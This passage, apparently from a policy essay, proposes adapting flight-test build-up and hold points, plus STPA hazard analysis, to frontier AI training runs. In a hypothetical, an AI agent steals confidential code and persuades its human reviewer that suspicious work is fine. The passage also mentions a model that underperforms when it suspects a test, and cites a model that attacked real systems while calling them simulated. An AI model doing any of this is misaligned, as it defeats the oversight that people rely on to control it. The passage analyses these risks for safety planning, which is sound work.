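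| Small experiments on models weaker than those already assessed | A shared permit with firm limits, plus a short hazard analysis for each experiment | The team or its safety officer |
| The largest training runs, first internal use, release | A separate permit with forecasts and hold points | The independent authority |

### How test pilots build up to a dangerous manoeuvre

Suppose the US Air Force wants to know how a new fighter behaves in a large sideslip, when its nose points well to one side of its direction of travel. Too much sideslip can make the pilot lose control, so the team starts with a small angle and works up to larger ones, a method test pilots call build-up.

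1. **Predict.** Engineers run the manoeuvre in a simulator and record the angles, rates and loads they expect.
2. **Fly a small step.** The pilot follows a test card, which gives the limits, the conditions for going ahead, and the point at which to break off.
3. **Compare.** Engineers in a control room check the live data against the prediction.
4. **Go on or stop.** If the two agree closely enough, the control room clears the pilot for the next step.

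The team also ends the flight if the engineers lose a safety measurement or their analysis shows that the next step might exceed a limit, even if the flight hasn't broken one yet. These rules come from *Test Control and Conduct* (2019), which applies at Edwards Air Force Base, the US Air Force's test centre in California.

Judging whether measurements match predictions closely enough requires a numerical limit. In *Outcome-Based Framework for Online Model Validation and Risk Awareness* (2022), Air Force testers Jurado and McGehee give the example of a T-38 jet trainer whose measured sideslip must stay within 2 degrees of the predicted angle. If it strays further, the team may have to review the data on the ground before trying the next condition. Jurado and McGehee also criticize such limits as subjective, because the limits come from an organization's habits and don't show how close the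 aircraft is to losing control.

The Air Force Test Center's *Test Safety Review Policy* (2022) requires teams to stop a test when results are worse than predicted. It treats an "unfavorable departure from predicted simulation/analysis" as an unexpected test event, as it does events such as damage and exceeded limits. When a team sees or suspects one of these events, it puts the test on hold and consults a safety officer from outside the project. If the officer confirms the event, related tests stay on hold, but unrelated ones can continue. The team then writes down what happened, the suspected cause and how it proposes to resume. Only the official who accepted the test's risk, or someone more senior, can let it resume.

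The policy also makes it easier to add caution than to remove it. Adding a step to a build-up counts as a minor change, but putting the steps in an order that breaks the build-up requires a safety review. If new information raises a test's risk level, approval must come from the official responsible for the higher level. If the information lowers the risk level, the official for the original level must still agree.

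The *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025) requires the team at Edwards to log a confirmed event within one working day. To count as independent, reviewers must have no stake in the project that would directly affect their finances, professional standing or reputation. The handbook also advises against using the main contractor's staff as reviewers because their company stands to gain. By that standard, an AI developer's safety team would not be independent if its members held company shares. The review authority would need outside members, or staff whose pay and careers did not depend on the model.

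Build-up avoids one problem that research poses for a safety management system. The Air Force admits that the chance of an accident is difficult to calculate with confidence when a system is new and unproven. With build-up, engineers only need to predict a measurement, such as an angle, to decide whether to take the next step, and they find out within minutes whether they were right. An AI developer can likewise predict a test score and check it, even though 20 releases are too few to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

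The comparison with flight testing is limited because engineers know the physics of flight well enough to predict a good deal about each step from the one before, while a model's abilities can jump between tests. A pilot can also end a sideslip test by straightening the aircraft. Developers, however, have the advantage of being able to go back to a saved copy of the model.

### Starting from who controls what

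Leveson turned her view of safety as a control problem into a method for finding hazards, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It starts from a map of who controls what, not from past accidents, and has four steps:

1. List the losses that people want to avoid, and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who gives orders to whom, and what information comes back.
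3. Ask how each order could be unsafe.
4. Work out why somebody might give that unsafe order, or why a sound order might not take effect.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to an imaginary AI company. The company uses an AI agent to help with research but does not fully trust it, and the agent can read confidential code and browse the web. Mylius listed 18 hazards and analysed one, in which the agent sends the code to outsiders. The map of the system covered the agent, its users, the AI models that monitor it, the person who reviews suspicious work, and the team that runs the safeguards.

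One of the orders on the map is the safeguards team's order to shut the agent down. STPA asks four questions about it.

| How the order could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The team leaves the agent running while it steals code |
| Somebody gives it wrongly | The team shuts the agent down when nothing has happened |
| It comes at the wrong time | The team waits after an attempted theft |
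| It lasts the wrong length of time | The agent stays off long after the investigation has finished |

Mylius then asked why the team might wait. Managers might want to finish an urgent project, or the team might think closer monitoring was enough. Decision-makers might underestimate the harm a theft would cause. Security staff might lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research managers resist. No part fails in this scenario, so an engineer looking for faulty parts could miss it.

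Two other scenarios involve missing checks. In one, the company clears the agent's memory between tasks, but a software bug leaves some of it in place and nobody verifies that the clearing worked. In the other, the agent persuades the human reviewer that suspicious work is fine, and nobody checks the reviewer's decisions.

Mylius compared the results with an earlier published sketch of a safety case for the same scenario and found causes that the sketch had not addressed. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of methods, because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius does not argue that only STPA could have found these causes. The analysis covers one threat, leaves out everything before the company starts using the agent, and does not examine a real company's systems. Mylius recommends that a developer try the method on one threat, with one or two people, and record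 the cost.

The best evidence that the approach can be worthwhile comes from outside AI safety. In a Google trial that Mylius cites, two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of the company's services. Fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made in hindsight, but the benefit is large for so little work.

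STPA would also be a good way to check the adapted system. A hold point can fail if nobody runs the test, a faulty test stops a harmless run, the stop comes after employees have started using the model, or somebody lifts the hold too soon.

### An invented training run

In a hypothetical example, a developer plans a 100-day training run and has 100 hacking tasks to measure how dangerous the model is. Its staff predict that the finished model will complete 20% of them, and they think there is an 80% chance that the result will fall between 10% and 30%. The company's framework requires its strongest safeguards if a model completes 60% of the tasks.

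On day 50 the model completes 46%.

Management of change does not trigger a review, because the team has used the approved data, code, computing power and staff, and nobody has proposed a departure from the plan. The framework's threshold does not stop the run either, because 46% is below 60%. If those were the only rules, training could continue for another 50 days on a model that is already more than twice as capable at hacking as the company expected the finished one to be. The model would still have the security that staff had planned for a much weaker one.

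Under a surprise rule, the run stops because 46% is above the top of the forecast range. Staff save a copy of the model, cut its network access and bar employees from using it. The company's other projects continue.

| Question | Who answers it | What they look at |
|---|---|---|
| Is the score real? | A safety officer from outside the project | A repeat of the test, and a search for its answers in the training data |
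| Why was the forecast wrong? | The training team and the forecasters | Scores from earlier saved copies, and results on other tests |
| Are the safeguards still good enough? | Security staff and an outside evaluator | What an attacker could do with this model, or with a stronger one |
| Can the run go on, and how far? | The independent authority | All of the above, plus a new forecast |

The officer would first check whether chance could explain the result. If the model completes 46 of 100 tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind is probably between 37% and 56%, well above the forecast range. If it completed nine of only 20 tasks, the interval would be 26% to 66%, and the officer would need more tasks before ruling out chance. Demsher's handbook makes a similar distinction between real and apparent surprises. If a faulty instrument wrongly shows that an aircraft exceeded a limit,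 the team fixes the instrument and does not count an unexpected event.

Suppose the score is real, and the training team guesses that a new set of programming tasks taught the model more about hacking than expected. Build-up lets the team test that guess. The team predicts a new range for the model's score after five more days of training, and the authority allows only those five days. If the score falls outside that range, the explanation was probably wrong and the run stops again. The authority could also require the strongest safeguards before any further training, since the model is now 14 points from the threshold.

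### How the surprise rule could fail

A forecaster can avoid surprises by predicting a range so wide that almost any score fits. If the staff had predicted 5% to 60%, the run would not have stopped. Requiring the company to prepare safeguards for the top of the range before it starts training would discourage overly wide ranges, because the company would have to build its strongest safeguards at the beginning.

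The authority should also record how often forecasts miss. Outcomes should fall outside an 80% range about one time in five. With true 80% ranges, 30 separate forecasts would all come true only about 1 time in 800, so if that happened, the authority could conclude that the ranges were too wide.

Bad tests are harder to deal with. If the answers have leaked into the training data, the score will be too high and the run will stop unnecessarily, which wastes time but does little harm. If staff don't know how to draw out the model's abilities, or the model behaves differently because it suspects a test, the score will be too low and the run will continue when it should stop. The Air Force's wording covers only unfavourable departures from a prediction, but a developer should investigate large departures in both directions. If the model in the example had scored 3%, the most likely explanation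 would be a faulty test.

The third weakness is pressure to change the forecast. After the 46% result, the team could write a new forecast of 40% to 60%, and the paperwork would no longer show that the result was a surprise. NASA did something close to this when its reviewers decided that O-ring erosion was an expected condition.

During a flight test in Roswell, New Mexico, in April 2011, a crew was practising take-offs on one engine in an experimental Gulfstream G650 business jet. The wing stalled before the stall warning came on, the right wingtip hit the runway, and the two pilots and two engineers on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Gulfstream's target speed for the manoeuvre was too low and that the test team had made "persistent and increasingly aggressive" attempts to reach it.

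The aircraft had twice before rolled without any command from the pilots. The company did not fully investigate either roll, according to Weener (2013), a board member who presented the case to Boeing's test staff. The team also adjusted the pilots' technique to reach a target speed that was wrong. The board announced its findings under the title *Aggressive Test Flight Schedule, Overlooked Errors Led to Stall and Crash*. Under the Air Force's policy, either roll would probably have put the take-off tests on hold until someone outside the team had reviewed them.

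The team that wrote the first forecast should not be able to replace it alone. The original would stay on record, and the authority would approve a new one only after reading an explanation of why the first was wrong. This would not be complete protection, because an explanation can be plausible but wrong, as Thiokol's was in 1984.

### Paperwork and judgement

One objection is that these permits and forecasts would replace people's judgement with forms. The national laboratories and flight testing both give this objection some support. The handbook for the 412th Test Wing at Edwards is 120 pages long, draws on more than 20 other documents, and includes a table showing which official each kind of amendment goes to.

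But the same organization tries hard to keep people thinking for themselves. The Edwards rules warn that a test card is not "direction to do something unwise". Anyone in the aircraft or the control room can recommend ending a test, and either the pilot or the test director can end it. The Air Force Test Center's policy tells staff not to assume a test is safe just because it has been approved. It also allows a shorter review for tests that are no riskier than normal operations, so reviewers can save their time for the dangerous ones.

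STPA can also produce a lot of documentation. Mylius limits this by choosing the loss that matters most and following up only the unsafe control actions that could lead to it. The team still has to draw the whole control structure first, which takes considerable effort at a company that reorganizes often.

The forecast takes up only a line or two, and it requires more judgement than most safety forms because the forecaster has to commit to a number that the next test may prove wrong. The rest of the permit is more likely to become empty paperwork, particularly if staff copy each permit from the last one.

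### Rivals that do not stop

A developer that stops while its competitors continue may lose ground to less careful ones. How much it loses depends on how often the rule stops a run and for how long. Suppose a 100-day run has five hold points with four tests at each, which makes 20 forecasts. Even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, each result has a 10% chance of landing above an 80% range, so chance alone would cause about two stops per run. If each stop lasted three days, the run would take six days longer, or 6%. A 95% range would reduce this to about one stop every two runs, but some smaller surprises would no longer stop the run.

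Developers have already accepted longer delays, including OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's postponed pretraining run. Leveson's simulation of NASA's Moon programme suggested that rushing saves little time. AI development may not work the same way, but a company that stops a flawed 100-day run on day 50 saves the cost of the remaining 50 days.

None of this fully answers the objection. Genuine surprises could take much longer than three days to resolve, and they would be most common when a developer was making unusually fast progress and would lose the most by stopping. Its leaders might then drop a voluntary rule. A law that applied the same rule to every large developer would remove much of the disadvantage within one country, though it would not bind rivals abroad.

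### Dangers that nobody thought to test for

Any system built on hold points has a serious problem when nobody has made a forecast, because then no forecast can fail. Flight testing only partly solves this.

Jurado and McGehee's alternative to the 2-degree limit helps somewhat. Designers simulate many altered versions of an aircraft and record which ones the pilot would lose control of. During a flight, the computer estimates which version best matches the real aircraft. Jurado and McGehee tried this in three simulated cases, all of which would have failed the 2-degree limit. In the first, the aircraft closely matched versions that had flown safely, so the test could continue. In the second, the match was too uncertain to rule out a dangerous version. In the third, the aircraft did not match any version the designers had simulated. The engineers would then know that their predictions no longer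 applied, though not what was wrong with the aircraft.

An AI developer could use general tests in the same way. If a model did far better than expected at programming, mathematics and long tasks, staff would have reason to stop and redo their hazard analysis, even if tests for every listed danger gave normal results. Claude Mythos Preview's jump in time horizon would have been a warning of this kind.

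General tests would not have revealed the tendency that made Claude Mythos 5 attack real systems while describing them as simulated. Anthropic had not tested for it, so it had no forecast to compare with the model's behavior. STPA might have done better, because an analyst can ask what would happen if an agent mistook real targets for simulated ones, even if no agent has been seen doing so. But someone still has to think of that question, and Mylius's analysis took its list of hazards as given.

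Limits on what the model can access depend least on predicting risks, so permits should start with strict access limits, and the authority should relax them one step at a time, as regulators do with experimental aircraft. These limits no longer protect against misuse or accidents once a developer publishes the model's weights.
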